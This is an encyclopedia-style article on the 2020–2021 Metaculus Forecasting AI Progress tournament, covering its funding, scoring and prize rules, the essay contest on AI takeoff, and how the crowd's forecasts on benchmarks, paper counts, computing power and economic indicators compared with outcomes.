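# The Metaculus Forecasting AI Progress Tournament, 2020–2021

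## Who commissioned the tournament, who ran it and who took part

The Forecasting AI Progress tournament was a public contest in predicting the near future of artificial intelligence. Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran it from 9 December 2020 to mid-April 2021 and offered $50,000 in prizes. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the forecasts. Entrants gave probabilities for quantities that could be looked up later, such as the best score on a standard image-recognition test, the speed of the top supercomputer, the number of papers in a research field or the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Most of the answers would be known within about two years, though a few would take more than six.

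On the tournament's home page, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress*, the organisers said they wanted a "massive dataset" of AI forecasts over many time-frames. They planned to use it to train models that combine forecasts as well as possible, and to use those models to build "a highly accurate map of the future of AI". Tamay Besiroglu, who announced the contest the week before it opened, also spoke of a map but called the tournament a proof of concept for putting probabilities on questions about AI. A proof of concept is a much easier standard to meet, because the forecasts only have to carry some information.

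Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a notice to entrants, required anyone who wanted a prize to answer every question, including long-range ones that would resolve too late to affect the prizes. The organisers wanted a dataset of forecasts over many time horizons so that they could measure how accuracy changes as the horizon lengthens.

### Metaculus and its forecasts

Metaculus collects probability forecasts from thousands of users on subjects from science to geopolitics. Users earn points for accuracy, and the site combines their answers into a single public forecast. *2020 forecasting in review*, a round-up by the writer of a forecasting newsletter, credited the site with "a pretty good track record" and mentioned a 2020 contest in which its users generally did better than infectious disease experts at forecasting Covid-19. Metaculus still runs tournaments, including one in early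 2026 that compared 173 forecasting bots with one another and with expert human forecasters.

The questions discussed here are continuous, meaning that the answer is a number and the forecaster spreads probability over a range of possible values. Metaculus staff define a forecast as a curve f(x) over a stated range, plus two probabilities, p_low and p_high, that the answer falls below or above that range. The total probability must be one, so p_low + p_high + ∫f(x)dx = 1. If the question's wording rules out answers beyond one end of the range, the probability for that end is zero.

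Such a curve can be summarised by its quartiles, the three values that divide it into four equally likely parts. One question asked how many papers on few-shot learning (teaching a system from a handful of examples) would appear on the preprint archive arXiv in the six months to 14 June 2021. The combined forecast had quartiles of about 695, 746 and 813, meaning a one-in-four chance of fewer than 695 papers, an even chance of fewer than 746, and a one-in-four chance of more than 813. The true count was 744.

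Many of the questions concerned benchmarks, which are fixed tests on which researchers score AI systems to compare them with each other and with earlier systems. COCO, for instance, tests whether a system can find and outline objects in photographs. For most of the benchmark questions, forecasters had to predict the state of the art, the best result that anyone would have reported by a given date.

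*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) is the main analysis of the results. To judge whether the crowd expected too much or too little, it uses the outcome percentile, which is the share of the forecast's probability that lay below the true value. This measure works for both paper counts and test scores. For the few-shot papers it was 48, so the true value was very close to the forecast's median.

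On some benchmarks, lower scores are better. The language benchmark One Billion Word uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a system predicts the next word. The record for January 2022 was 20.25, and only 8% of the forecast's probability lay below that. Prieto flipped such percentiles, turning 8 into 92, so that a high percentile always means that AI moved faster than the crowd expected. Over many questions, an unbiased forecaster with the right amount of doubt would see outcome percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100. If they bunch near the top, the forecaster underestimated progress.

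Metaculus combines its users' forecasts in two ways, and the difference matters when judging this tournament. The Community Prediction is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. It is simple, and a few extreme forecasts barely change it. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with better records and then "extremises" the result, which means making it more confident. The rationale for extremising is that people's judgements have systematic biases that a formula can compensate for.

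The Metaculus Prediction is sharper when the good forecasters are right, but it can also concentrate on the wrong values. On the One Billion Word question for January 2022, it formed a very narrow peak around the existing record, while the Community Prediction left more room for change. The record then improved. Prieto's analysis uses the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed, so its findings apply to the sharper of the two forecasts.

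### The money

The earliest record of the tournament, Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament*, dates from July 2019, well over a year before the first question opened. It records a $100,000 contract with Metaculus, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Good Ventures is a foundation that funds much of what Open Philanthropy recommends. The contract was part of Open Philanthropy's programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Carl Shulman recommended it as an external investigator, which meant that he was not on the full-time staff but his proposals went through the usual internal review. Open Philanthropy barred external investigators from recommending money for organisations they had ties to.

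No public record shows whether that contract paid for the $50,000 in prizes. Good Ventures says only that the money supported "work related to forecasting the future of machine learning" and does not break the sum down. The prize pool was half the contract, so the contract could have covered it. But Metaculus ran an earlier series of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020, and the contract may have paid for some of that work too.

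A second forecasting company, Hypermind, then joined. It sells crowd forecasts and has offices in France and the United States. In ActuIA's *Forecasting the evolution of artificial intelligence*, its co-founder Emile Servan-Schreiber said its clients included think tanks and large corporations. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* records a March 2021 contract worth $121,124 for Hypermind to collaborate with Metaculus, covering hardware and supercomputing, benchmarks, research trends, and economic and financial impact. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy.

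Prieto writes that the tournament's questions ran in parallel on Hypermind, but probably not all of them did. According to ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023*, Hypermind's contest had 26 questions on the same four themes. The third and last round on Metaculus also had 26 scored questions and looked ahead to 2023, so Hypermind most likely used that round's set or something close to it. Hypermind's prizes came to about $7,000, a small fraction of the contract, so most of the money must have gone on something other than rewarding forecasters.

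Hypermind was due to publish its collective forecasts in early April 2021. No assessment of their accuracy appears to be public, and Prieto left them out of the analysis. Comparing the two crowds' answers to the same questions would have helped to show whether errors in the Metaculus forecasts came from the habits of its users or from events that hardly anyone foresaw.

Hypermind also gathered a better-known set of AI forecasts, which are easy to confuse with those for the tournament. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned them, and they covered MATH and MMLU, benchmarks of mathematical problem-solving and general knowledge. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt reported that the first of these forecasts had done poorly, with actual performance far into the upper tail of the forecasters' predictions. Open Philanthropy also paid for that project, possibly through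 a second contract of March 2021, for $147,180, which its *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* lists without mentioning the tournament. Steinhardt's results don't directly measure how Hypermind's forecasters did on the tournament's questions.

### Advisers and organisers

Metaculus named six advisers, three of whom worked at OpenAI. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage were research scientists on OpenAI's policy team, and Brundage was also an affiliate of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Carroll "Max" Wainwright worked on technical AI safety at OpenAI and had co-founded Metaculus, so the board was not wholly independent of the organiser. Owain Evans was a research scientist on AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute. Saurabh Mishra managed Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly compilation of AI statistics that tracks many of the same kinds of numbers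 as the tournament did. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, was vice-president of research at the AI Foundation, a company.

It is unclear how much these people shaped the questions, because Metaculus published their biographies but not their duties. The organisers are harder to identify. Besiroglu is the only person linked to the launch in the public record and, according to Wikipedia, had also written a Metaculus post about another prize, the Bentham Prize, in January 2020.

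### The forecasters

Anyone could enter the tournament, unlike the earlier question series, whose forecasters Prieto describes as a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. Metaculus does not appear to have published a breakdown of the tournament's entrants by occupation or expertise.

Among the questions that had resolved by June 2023, participation was highest in the first round, where each question drew between 35 and 100 forecasters, with a median of 65. The busiest question, on recognising images after seeing a single example of each kind, attracted 100 people who made 314 predictions. Second-round questions drew 30 to 50 forecasters, with a median of 39. Third-round questions, which involved the longest-range forecasts, drew 26 to 39, with a median of 31.

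Those crowds were also largely the same people from question to question. For the second round, Metaculus lists 94 players, of whom only 20 answered all 24 scored questions and 40 answered just one. For the third round, it lists 76 players, of whom 25 answered all 26 questions and 30 answered just one. A typical third-round question had 26 to 39 forecasters, so those 25 must have made up most of the crowd nearly every time. This was probably partly because prizewinners had to answer every question. The overlap makes the 69 resolved questions considerably less informative than 69 independent tests, because if two dozen people shared a mistaken view of, say, how fast a research field would grow, the mistake would show up on every question about that field.

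The old leaderboards are still on Metaculus' *Contests* page, which lists entrants by username. The table gives the top five, with their points, for the whole tournament and for its last two rounds.

| Place | All three rounds | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PepeS (2,372) | PepeS (714) | jack (865) |
| 2 | Pablo (2,337) | Vang (660) | Cory (729) |
| 3 | datscilly (2,262) | ksipe (626) | Pablo (667) |
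| 4 | Cory (2,185) | Jgalt (598) | PepeS (648) |
| 5 | jack (2,044) | Cory (590) | elifland (640) |

The top five on the first-round board, as Metaculus now displays it, are datscilly, Cory, Vang, PepeS and SimonM, but this board is less reliable. It lists 45 questions for some players, though the round had only 29, and its points do not fit the overall totals. For example, it shows 605 points for Pablo, but subtracting the other two rounds from Pablo's overall score leaves 1,147. Even so, PepeS and Cory are in the top five on every board, which would be unlikely by luck alone. This is weaker evidence of skill than three separate wins would be, because many questions reappeared in each round with a later date, so a forecaster with a good view of one benchmark could benefit from it three times.

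It is less certain that these people received the prize money. Metaculus says that a legacy leaderboard decided the payouts, presumably this one, but it does not seem to have published a list of payments. The overall leaderboard credits jack, in fifth place, with 74 questions, while 15 others in the top 100 have the full 75. If Metaculus strictly applied its rule that prizewinners must answer every question, the fifth prize would have gone to Vang, who came sixth with all 75. ksipe, who came third in the second round, is also one question short.

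The contest also had a prize for essays on the future of AI, which drew more than 20 entries. Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest* lists the user ege_erdil among the winners, for an essay that applied a model of hyperbolic growth to the world economy.

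## How the questions, scoring and prizes worked

Entrants registered on Metaculus, opened a question's page and drew a probability curve over the possible answers. They could revise the curve as often as they liked until the question closed. The contest had three overlapping rounds, each open for about two months.

| Round | Looked ahead | Open to forecasts | Questions listed | Questions scored |
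|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | 6 months | mid-December 2020 to mid-February 2021 | 29 | 25 |
| Hill Climbing | 12 months | mid-January to mid-March 2021 | 29 | 24 |
| Deep Learning | 24 months | mid-February to mid-April 2021 | 30 | 26 |

Metaculus counted the 6-, 12- and 24-month periods from the day a round opened. Prieto's analysis instead uses the horizon, the time from when a question closed to when Metaculus settled its answer, or resolved it. For example, a first-round question on COCO closed on 14 February 2021 and resolved on 15 June, so its horizon was only four months.

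### The questions

Prieto sorts the questions into four kinds:

- **Benchmarks:** for example, the best score on COCO, measured in "box average precision", which rates how accurately a system draws boxes around the objects in a photograph.
- **Computing power:** for example, how much computation a dollar would buy on the best graphics processor, the type of chip on which most AI runs.
- **Paper counts:** for example, the number of new arXiv papers on few-shot learning.
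- **Economic indicators:** for example, the weight of information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms.

Metaculus asked about COCO once in each round: for June 2021, then for January 2022, and finally for February 2023.

Each round also had a few long-range questions, which Metaculus called "out-of-sample", that did not count towards the prizes. Metaculus gave conflicting accounts of the cut-off. In a notice posted with the first round, it said that questions resolving after about mid-February 2022 would not count. The Deep Learning round had its own prize money, but its main questions looked ahead to February 2023, so this cut-off would have excluded them. The round's leaderboard gives points for up to 26 questions, so Metaculus evidently did not apply the early cut-off.

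Metaculus's lists give different totals for the number of questions. The lists for each round add up to 88, but the leaderboard for the whole tournament lists 81 and shows at most 75 for any player. The table's figure of 25 for the first round is 75 minus the 24 and 26 questions scored in the later rounds.

Prieto counted 111 questions, probably from longer lists. Metaculus now shows 34 questions for the second round and 31 for the third, which would leave 46 of his 111 for the first, and its current first-round board credits some players with 45. The longer lists may include questions that Metaculus abandoned. In January 2021, for example, it opened a near-copy of the COCO question, worded as "average precision" without "box". Twenty-five people forecast on the copy before Metaculus declared it ambiguous in March. None of this explains the gap between 88 and 81.

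### Points and the log score

According to the tournament rules, entrants earned points both for being accurate and for being more accurate than the other forecasters, so a rough answer to a hard question could still score well if everyone else's was worse. Metaculus averaged the points over the whole time a question was open, which rewarded people who forecast early and updated when news arrived. A change made in the last week of a two-month question affected only about an eighth of the average.

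The full formula combined logarithmic scoring with notional bets against every other player's forecast, according to an older Metaculus page about scoring. Metaculus later split the points into separate scores for accuracy and for performance against other people, and acknowledged that the old combination had been much harder to understand.

Metaculus also told entrants in the rules that they could expect the highest score by reporting their true beliefs. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. If someone believes an event has probability p but reports q, their expected score under a logarithmic rule is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p. The sum of proper scoring rules is also proper, so Metaculus could combine several without giving entrants an incentive to misreport their beliefs.

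Prieto judged the crowd by a simpler measure, the log score:

log score = log₂(f(x) / u(x))

Here x is the true value, f(x) is the density the forecast gave it, and u(x) is the density under a uniform forecast, which spreads probability evenly over the question's range. For questions on a logarithmic scale, the uniform forecast is even on that scale. A score of zero means the forecast did as well as the uniform one, and each additional point means twice the density at the true value.

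The second-round question about the best COCO score by 14 January 2022 resolved at 63.3. When it closed, the Metaculus Prediction had a median of 58.9 and put 93% of its probability below 63.3. Its log score was −2.17. Since 2 to the power −2.17 is about 0.22, it gave the true value about 0.22 times the density of a uniform forecast over the question's range, which would have scored better.

A good forecast can get a negative score on a single question. Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus, commenting on Prieto's analysis, gave the example of the sum of two dice. There are eleven possible totals, so a uniform forecast gives each a probability of one in eleven. A perfect forecast gives lower probabilities to 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12, which are rarer than the middle totals. One or another of those six totals comes up a third of the time, and the perfect forecast then scores below zero. Its average over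 many throws would be positive, so averages are more informative than single results.

Entrants earned points over the full two months, whereas Prieto later calculated log scores for the forecasts as they stood when each question closed. Entrants therefore had little to gain from improving their forecasts at the last minute.

### Prizes and the temptation to exaggerate

Metaculus paid prizes to the top five forecasters in each round and awarded the Bayes Prize, also paid, to the top five across all three rounds. The Dreyfus Prize was for essays, and its entrants did not have to forecast.

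| Rank | Maximum Likelihood | Hill Climbing | Deep Learning | Bayes | Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $2,200 | $3,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 | $2,250 |
| 2nd | $1,500 | $2,000 | $1,750 | $5,000 | $1,750 |
| 3rd | $1,300 | $1,750 | $1,300 | $3,500 | $1,250 |
| 4th | $1,100 | $1,250 | $1,050 | $2,500 | $750 |
| 5th | $900 | $1,000 | $900 | $1,500 | $500 |
| Total | $7,000 | $9,000 | $7,500 | $20,000 | $6,500 |

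A forecaster who came first in every round and overall would have won $15,200.

Entrants had to answer every question in a round to be eligible for its prizes, and every question in the tournament to be eligible for the Bayes Prize. One forecast per question was enough, and questions that proved ambiguous were exempt. The Hill Climbing and Deep Learning prizes also required at least three comments on the questions. Metaculus allowed each person one account and barred entrants from forecasting the same questions on Hypermind.

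The organisers' advice to report true beliefs was sound for maximising points but less sound for winning money, because the prizes depended on rank. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which two forecasters compete on a single event. The first believes it has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a common proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, this exaggeration lowers her expected score only from 0.84 to about 0.82.

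Witkowski and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no events, no contest that picks its winner by a fixed formula can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Such a formula can produce only a finite number of results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest report must do at least as well as the honest one. They propose a lottery in which forecasters with better scores have better odds. For many independent events, they run a lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize.

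People play for rank in real contests. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Witkowski and colleagues recount that he modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Metaculus also paid the top five. On its questions, forecasters could have exaggerated by drawing a narrower curve than they believed in, or by moving it away from everyone else's.

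The temptation to distort forecasts was probably weaker here than in the two-person example. Nuño Sempere and a co-author point out, in a post on incentive problems in tournaments such as those on Metaculus, that prizes for the top few distort forecasts more when there are fewer questions. Each round of this tournament had at least 24 questions that counted. Entrants also could not see who was ahead and gamble to catch up, because all three rounds had closed before the first round's answers were due in June 2021.

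Many questions covered the same ground, so a player could score several times on one bold view. A bad gamble could not take a player's winnings below zero. On the third-round leaderboard, fifth place won $900. Sixth place, only 23 points behind, won nothing, as did the player in last place, with −1,419 points.

Nobody seems to have tested whether entrants exaggerated their forecasts. Exaggeration might not have harmed the crowd's forecast, since Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. But the Metaculus Prediction already made the crowd's view more confident, so exaggerated forecasts could have made it overconfident. Metaculus later removed the sudden drop in prizes after fifth place by sharing them out according to score, as it explained in *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores*.

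### The essay contest

Metaculus held an essay competition, the Dreyfus Prize, almost a year after the last round closed. It was named after Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher known for his analyses of the limits of AI. Metaculus accepted essays from 8 February to 16 April 2022, and each had to include at least three Metaculus forecasts. Quality counted for two-thirds of the judging and relevance for one-third. The organisers had hoped for essays that turned the tournament's forecasts into a coherent view of AI's future, but the winners relied mostly on other Metaculus questions, many of them about the distant future.

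Four people wrote the five winning essays. The essay closest to the tournament's subject was *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* by the user AABoyles, which compares earlier Metaculus forecasts with what AI later achieved. AABoyles judged that progress had surprised forecasters in programming and the video game StarCraft, and somewhat in image generation. Shortly before an AI system beat a professional StarCraft player in January 2019, forecasters had expected this to take another 18 months. AABoyles judged that forecasters had not been surprised by progress in protein folding, poker or Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

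This is weak evidence that forecasters generally underestimate AI progress. AABoyles started with a list of recent AI successes tweeted by Miles Brundage, which leaves out the tasks on which AI had disappointed people. But the essay adds some unsolved problems, including the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which AI had failed to master by the date forecasters expected. AABoyles also admitted to not setting a threshold for "surprise" in advance.

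The other winners wrote about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, Marius Hobbhahn showed that Metaculus forecasts were inconsistent. The median forecasts for the time between artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, and superintelligence were about 7 and 13 months on two versions of the question. Yet forecasters expected AI to take 15 years, from 2042 to 2057, to go from meeting an easy definition of AGI to meeting a strict one, and even the strict one was less demanding than superintelligence. Forecasts about economic growth also implied a slower change. Hobbhahn took the forecasts as a whole to be mild evidence against a sudden leap.

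Ege Erdil won with two essays. In *Hyperbolic takeoff*, he modelled the output x of AI systems that can improve themselves as dx/dt = r·x^(1+B). If B is above zero, growth keeps accelerating and x becomes infinite after a time x(0)^(−B)/(B·r). Erdil took B to be about 0.5, from a model that David Roodman had fitted to the history of the world economy. He estimated r at about 3 from the revenue and investment of AI companies in 2021. With these values, x would become infinite in about eight months if the world put its entire output into improving AI from the day AGI arrived. When he allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, the median time was three months, with a 25% chance that it would take more than a year. Erdil called the estimate of r, which rests on a single year of rough business figures, the slippery part of the model.

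His other essay, *Phase transitions and AGI*, is about when such a change might begin. The world economy doubled about nine times in the foraging era and between seven and eight times in the farming era. It has doubled about ten times since industry took over. Erdil used this record to calculate a 14% chance that the next transition would come within two more doublings, or about 40 years. Raising that to 50% would require evidence about six times as likely to appear if the transition were that close as if it were not. Erdil thought AI's progress by 2022 was far weaker evidence than that.

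The user steven0461 described a dozen ways the world might reach 2050 without transformative AI. According to Metaculus' summary, the most likely (21%) was that building it would take far more computing power than most people expected. The next most likely were that governments or others would agree to prevent or delay it (16%) and that a catastrophe would happen first (14%).

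## What the forecasters predicted and what happened

Prieto published a spreadsheet of the 69 questions that Metaculus had settled unambiguously by June 2023. It lists each result, the quartiles of the Metaculus Prediction when the question closed, and the likely causes of some of the misses. If the crowd had been unbiased and suitably uncertain, about a quarter of the results would have fallen into each of the four bands defined by the quartiles. The table below counts the results in each band. The last column counts results that showed faster progress than the crowd expected, including on measures such as perplexity, where lower is better.

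| Kind of question | Total | Below 25th percentile | 25th percentile to median | Median to 75th percentile | Above 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Paper counts | 17 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Computing power | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 69 | 23 | 18 | 13 | 15 |

All 15 results above the 75th percentile were benchmark scores. Of the 37 results of other kinds, 30 fell below the median.

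These counts use the quartiles because a few of the outcome percentiles in the spreadsheet are inconsistent with them. For example, the spreadsheet lists an outcome percentile of 12 for the largest AI training run by January 2022, but the result of 13,542 petaFLOPS-days was above the forecast's 25th percentile of 8,407.

The next table shows eleven of the forecasts. The "middle half" runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

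| Question | Middle half of forecast | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO record, January 2022 (box average precision) | 57.6–62.1 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| PASCAL-Context record, June 2021 (%) | 58.94–59.01 | 58.95 | 60.50 |
| SQuAD2.0 record, February 2023 (%) | 91.35–92.53 | 91.85 | 90.94 |
| Top score on Montezuma's Revenge, February 2023 | 98,544–1,501,456 | 1,483,982 | 43,791 |
| Language-processing papers, year to January 2022 | 9,142–10,083 | 9,582 | 8,066 |
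| Few-shot learning papers, two years to February 2023 | 4,000–4,979 | 4,477 | 4,089 |
| Graphics processor performance per dollar, January 2022 | 63.7–73.8 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
| Largest training run by February 2023 (petaFLOPS-days) | 26,933–116,672 | 57,278 | 31,713 |
| Total power of the top 500 supercomputers, November 2021 (exaFLOPS) | 3.47–4.47 | 3.95 | 3.04 |
| Technology and communications share of the S&P 500, June 2021 (%) | 38.1–40.4 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
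| Alphabet's market value, February 2023 (trillions of dollars) | 1.54–2.20 | 1.84 | 1.05 |

### Benchmarks

Of the 32 benchmark results, 15 landed above the crowd's 75th percentile. If the crowd had been unbiased, about 8 would have. The 32 questions covered only 13 benchmarks and indices, and Metaculus asked about 12 of the 13 more than once.

On COCO, the object-detection test, forecasters underestimated progress in all three rounds. Their median forecast for June 2021 was 57.4, almost no change from the existing record. About a month after the question closed, a new paper beat the record, and the result was 58.7. Prieto could not tell why the forecasters had been so confident, because nobody had left a comment.

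The median forecast for the top COCO score in January 2022 was 58.9, which researchers had almost reached by the previous June. The actual score was 63.3. Prieto looked at a chart of COCO records and saw no sudden jump that would explain the miss. The median forecast for February 2023 was 63.5, which researchers had also nearly reached a year earlier, and the actual score was 65.4. The Community Prediction was slightly further off, at 62.8, according to Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (2021).

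The forecasts for PASCAL-Context, a test of labelling every pixel in a photograph, suggest a reason for such misses. For June 2021, the crowd put half of its probability between 58.94 and 59.01, but the result was 60.5. Prieto attributes the miss to forecasters anchoring on the current record as weeks passed without a new one. Someone beat the record after the question closed, by a margin unsurprising given the trend over several years.

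Something similar happened with an image-classification index that Metaculus defined for the tournament. The crowd's early forecast for June 2021 was close to the eventual result, but forecasters later lowered it, presumably because they saw no progress. Prieto adds that over a few months the dates of big conferences can matter more than the underlying pace of research.

If anchoring was the main problem, it should have hurt short-term forecasts the most, and the counts fit this. The result was above the forecast's 75th percentile on 7 of 11 benchmark questions in the first round, 5 of 10 in the second and 3 of 11 in the third. When forecasters looked two years ahead, they gave wider distributions and expected records to rise.

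The forecasters then overestimated progress on some benchmarks. SQuAD2.0 tests whether a system can answer questions about a passage, or recognise that the passage contains no answer. The record was 90.94% in June 2021 and had not changed by February 2023. The crowd's median forecasts for the three dates were 90.74%, 91.05% and 91.85%. The record was above the crowd's 75th percentile in the first round and below its 25th in the third.

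The record on WikiSQL, a test of turning ordinary questions into database queries, also did not improve, staying at 87.8%. The crowd's forecast for June 2021 was almost exactly right, but it expected 91.6% by February 2023. Records on old tests may stop improving only because researchers have stopped competing on them.

The oddest case is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which players must explore for a long time before earning any points. The top score stayed at 43,791, while the median forecast for February 2023 was about 1.48 million, 34 times higher. But the forecast had two peaks, one at the existing record and the other near the top of the range. Forecasters evidently expected either no change or a much higher score. Because they put so much probability on no change, the forecast earned the fourth-highest log score of the 69. Prieto calls such scores "slightly fake" because the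 result was at the lower limit of the question's range.

Confusion about the rules or the existing record may partly explain a few of the 15 apparent underestimates. Throughout the time the question on Cityscapes, a test of labelling street scenes, was open, the crowd's forecast for June 2021 was below the record listed on Papers With Code, a website that tracked benchmark results. Prieto could not work out why. For the language benchmark WikiText-103, the small print limited how eligible systems could be trained, so forecasters who checked the same website found records that did not count.

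Published sources also differ on two of the results. For the image-classification index in January 2022, Prieto gives 123.71, while Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2021) gives 121.13. For June 2021, Prieto gives 120.87 and Metaculus (2020) gives 118.29. The gap is 2.58 points both times, which suggests a single correction to how the index was calculated. Using the lower figures moves the January result from just above the median to just below it, but the number of results above the 75th percentile is still 15.

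### Paper counts

Forecasters overestimated the number of papers in 15 of 17 questions. Their largest errors were in the big, established fields. Metaculus asked nine questions about computer vision, language processing and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. All nine results were below the median forecast, and eight were below the 25th percentile.

The crowd expected 9,582 language processing papers in the year to January 2022, but there were 8,066. Prieto notes that growth was surprisingly weak compared with earlier years, while the crowd had expected exponential growth to continue. The crowd also overestimated growth in computer vision. Its median forecasts were 19,667 papers for the first year and 44,676 for both years combined, which implies growth of roughly 27% from one year to the next. The actual counts were 17,249 and 37,123, which implies about 15%.

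The crowd did better on smaller fields. On eight questions about few-shot learning, systems that combine text with images or other media, and AI safety and interpretability, only one result fell below the crowd's 25th percentile. Few-shot learning was still growing fast, with 1,671 papers in the first year and about 45% more in the second, for a total of 4,089. The one low result was in AI safety and interpretability, where growth slowed. Forecasters expected 1,433 papers over two years and there were 1,211.

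Forecasters could not learn from these errors between rounds, because the first counts came in only after the last round had closed. Prieto also doubts that six-month paper counts are a good indicator of AI progress, since they may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

### Computing power

Forecasters' worst predictions about computing were on the price of graphics processors. Metaculus measured the best value on the market by dividing a chip's score on a standard graphics test by its price. Forecasters expected 62.9 points per dollar in June 2021 and 68.8 in January 2022, but the actual figures were 40.8 and 23.2.

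Prieto blames a price spike after the Covid-19 pandemic began, when supply chains were disrupted and cryptocurrency miners were buying processors. The chips themselves had not become slower. Metaculus' *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)* supports this explanation, since it lists a later, third result of 80.1, higher than either of the earlier medians. The crowd's error about prices over one unusual year is therefore poor evidence that it generally expects too much of hardware.

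The forecast for the largest training run was much better than the gap between the median and the result suggests. A petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day:

10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations

The median forecast for the compute used in the largest known training run by February 2023 was 57,278 petaFLOPS-days, or about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The result was 31,713, or about 2.7 × 10²⁴. The median was 1.8 times the result, but the record had more than doubled since January 2022, and the result fell within the middle half of the crowd's forecast. Metaculus could count only publicly known training runs, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until a month after the deadline.

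Several other questions used TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Forecasters overestimated their combined computing power for all three dates. They also expected the fastest machine in November 2022 to reach 1.28 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second), but it reached 1.10.

The forecasters underestimated the American share of the total for November 2022, predicting 38.6% when it was actually 43.7%. Prieto recalls that China had been under-reporting its machines, which would have raised the American share and lowered the total, so it may explain part of both errors. Prieto also questions whether the list is very informative about AI, because most of these supercomputers run scientific simulations and some of the fastest have no graphics processors.

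### Economic indicators

Most of the economic forecasts were close. The crowd expected technology and communications companies to make up 39.20% of the S&P 500 in June 2021, and the actual share was 39.16%. Forecasters were also close on American semiconductor production in April 2021 and on the share of software and information services in the American economy that year.

Both large misses were on share prices in February 2023. The median forecast for Alphabet's market value was $1.84 trillion, and the result was $1.05 trillion. Both figures are probably adjusted for inflation. Alphabet was worth about $1.2 trillion in 2023 dollars, and Metaculus (2020) specified 2020 dollars in a companion question about its value in December 2026.

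Technology shares fell heavily in 2022, which few people could have predicted in April 2021. But the forecast was optimistic even without the fall. Alphabet was worth about $1.46 trillion when the question closed, so Prieto calculated that the median forecast implied growth of about 12% a year. If the question was adjusted for inflation, that 12% was growth above inflation.

The other miss was on IGM, a fund that holds North American technology shares. Forecasters expected a price of $461 in 2019 dollars, and the result was $281. The same market fall probably explains both misses, so they amount to little more than one error. On the equivalent IGM question for June 2021, before the fall, the crowd's median forecast was $387 and the result was $393.

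### The size of the misses

Prieto did not think the biggest surprises were near misses. None seemed to result from a paper that happened to appear the day before the deadline and greatly improved the record.

In the spreadsheet, 14 results fell below the 10th percentile of the crowd's forecast and 24 fell between the 10th percentile and the median. These counts do not support Prieto's further claim that when the crowd was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. Still, an unbiased crowd would have had only about seven results below the 10th percentile. Three of the 14 are the Montezuma's Revenge and WikiSQL results that were exactly at the bottom of the range, where the percentile is misleading.

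Using the Community Prediction, the simpler combined forecast, instead of the Metaculus Prediction would have made little difference to the medians. For language-processing papers in 2021, the Community Prediction was 9,585 and the Metaculus Prediction was 9,582 (Metaculus, 2021). For graphics processors in June 2021, the Community Prediction was 63.9 points per dollar, slightly further from the result than the Metaculus Prediction of 62.9.

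### The questions left over

Of Prieto's 111 questions, 42 had no clear result by June 2023. Some never will, because Metaculus declared them ambiguous. Only the third question on graphics processors has clearly gained a result since then, resolving at 80.1.

At least 20 other questions appear to be still open in December 2026. Several concern 14 December or the end of the year, so their answers are due soon. The answer is overdue for a question about the record on ImageNet, a test of naming the main object in a photograph. Forecasters expected the record to be 91.9% in December 2024, but Metaculus had not posted a result by October 2025.

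| Open question | Median forecast | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's value, 14 December 2026 (trillions of 2020 dollars) | 3.02 | 2.24–4.26 |
| Metaculus's image-classification index, 14 December 2026 | 204 | 176–247 |
| Metaculus's object-detection index, 14 December 2026 | 188 | 162–220 |
| Language-processing papers, January 2021 to January 2030 | 110,000 | 86,000–147,000 |
| Fastest supercomputer, June 2030 (exaFLOPS) | 49.9 | 20.1–114 |
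| Largest training run, due at the end of 2030 (millions of petaFLOPS-days) | 71.9 | 7.0–1,100 |

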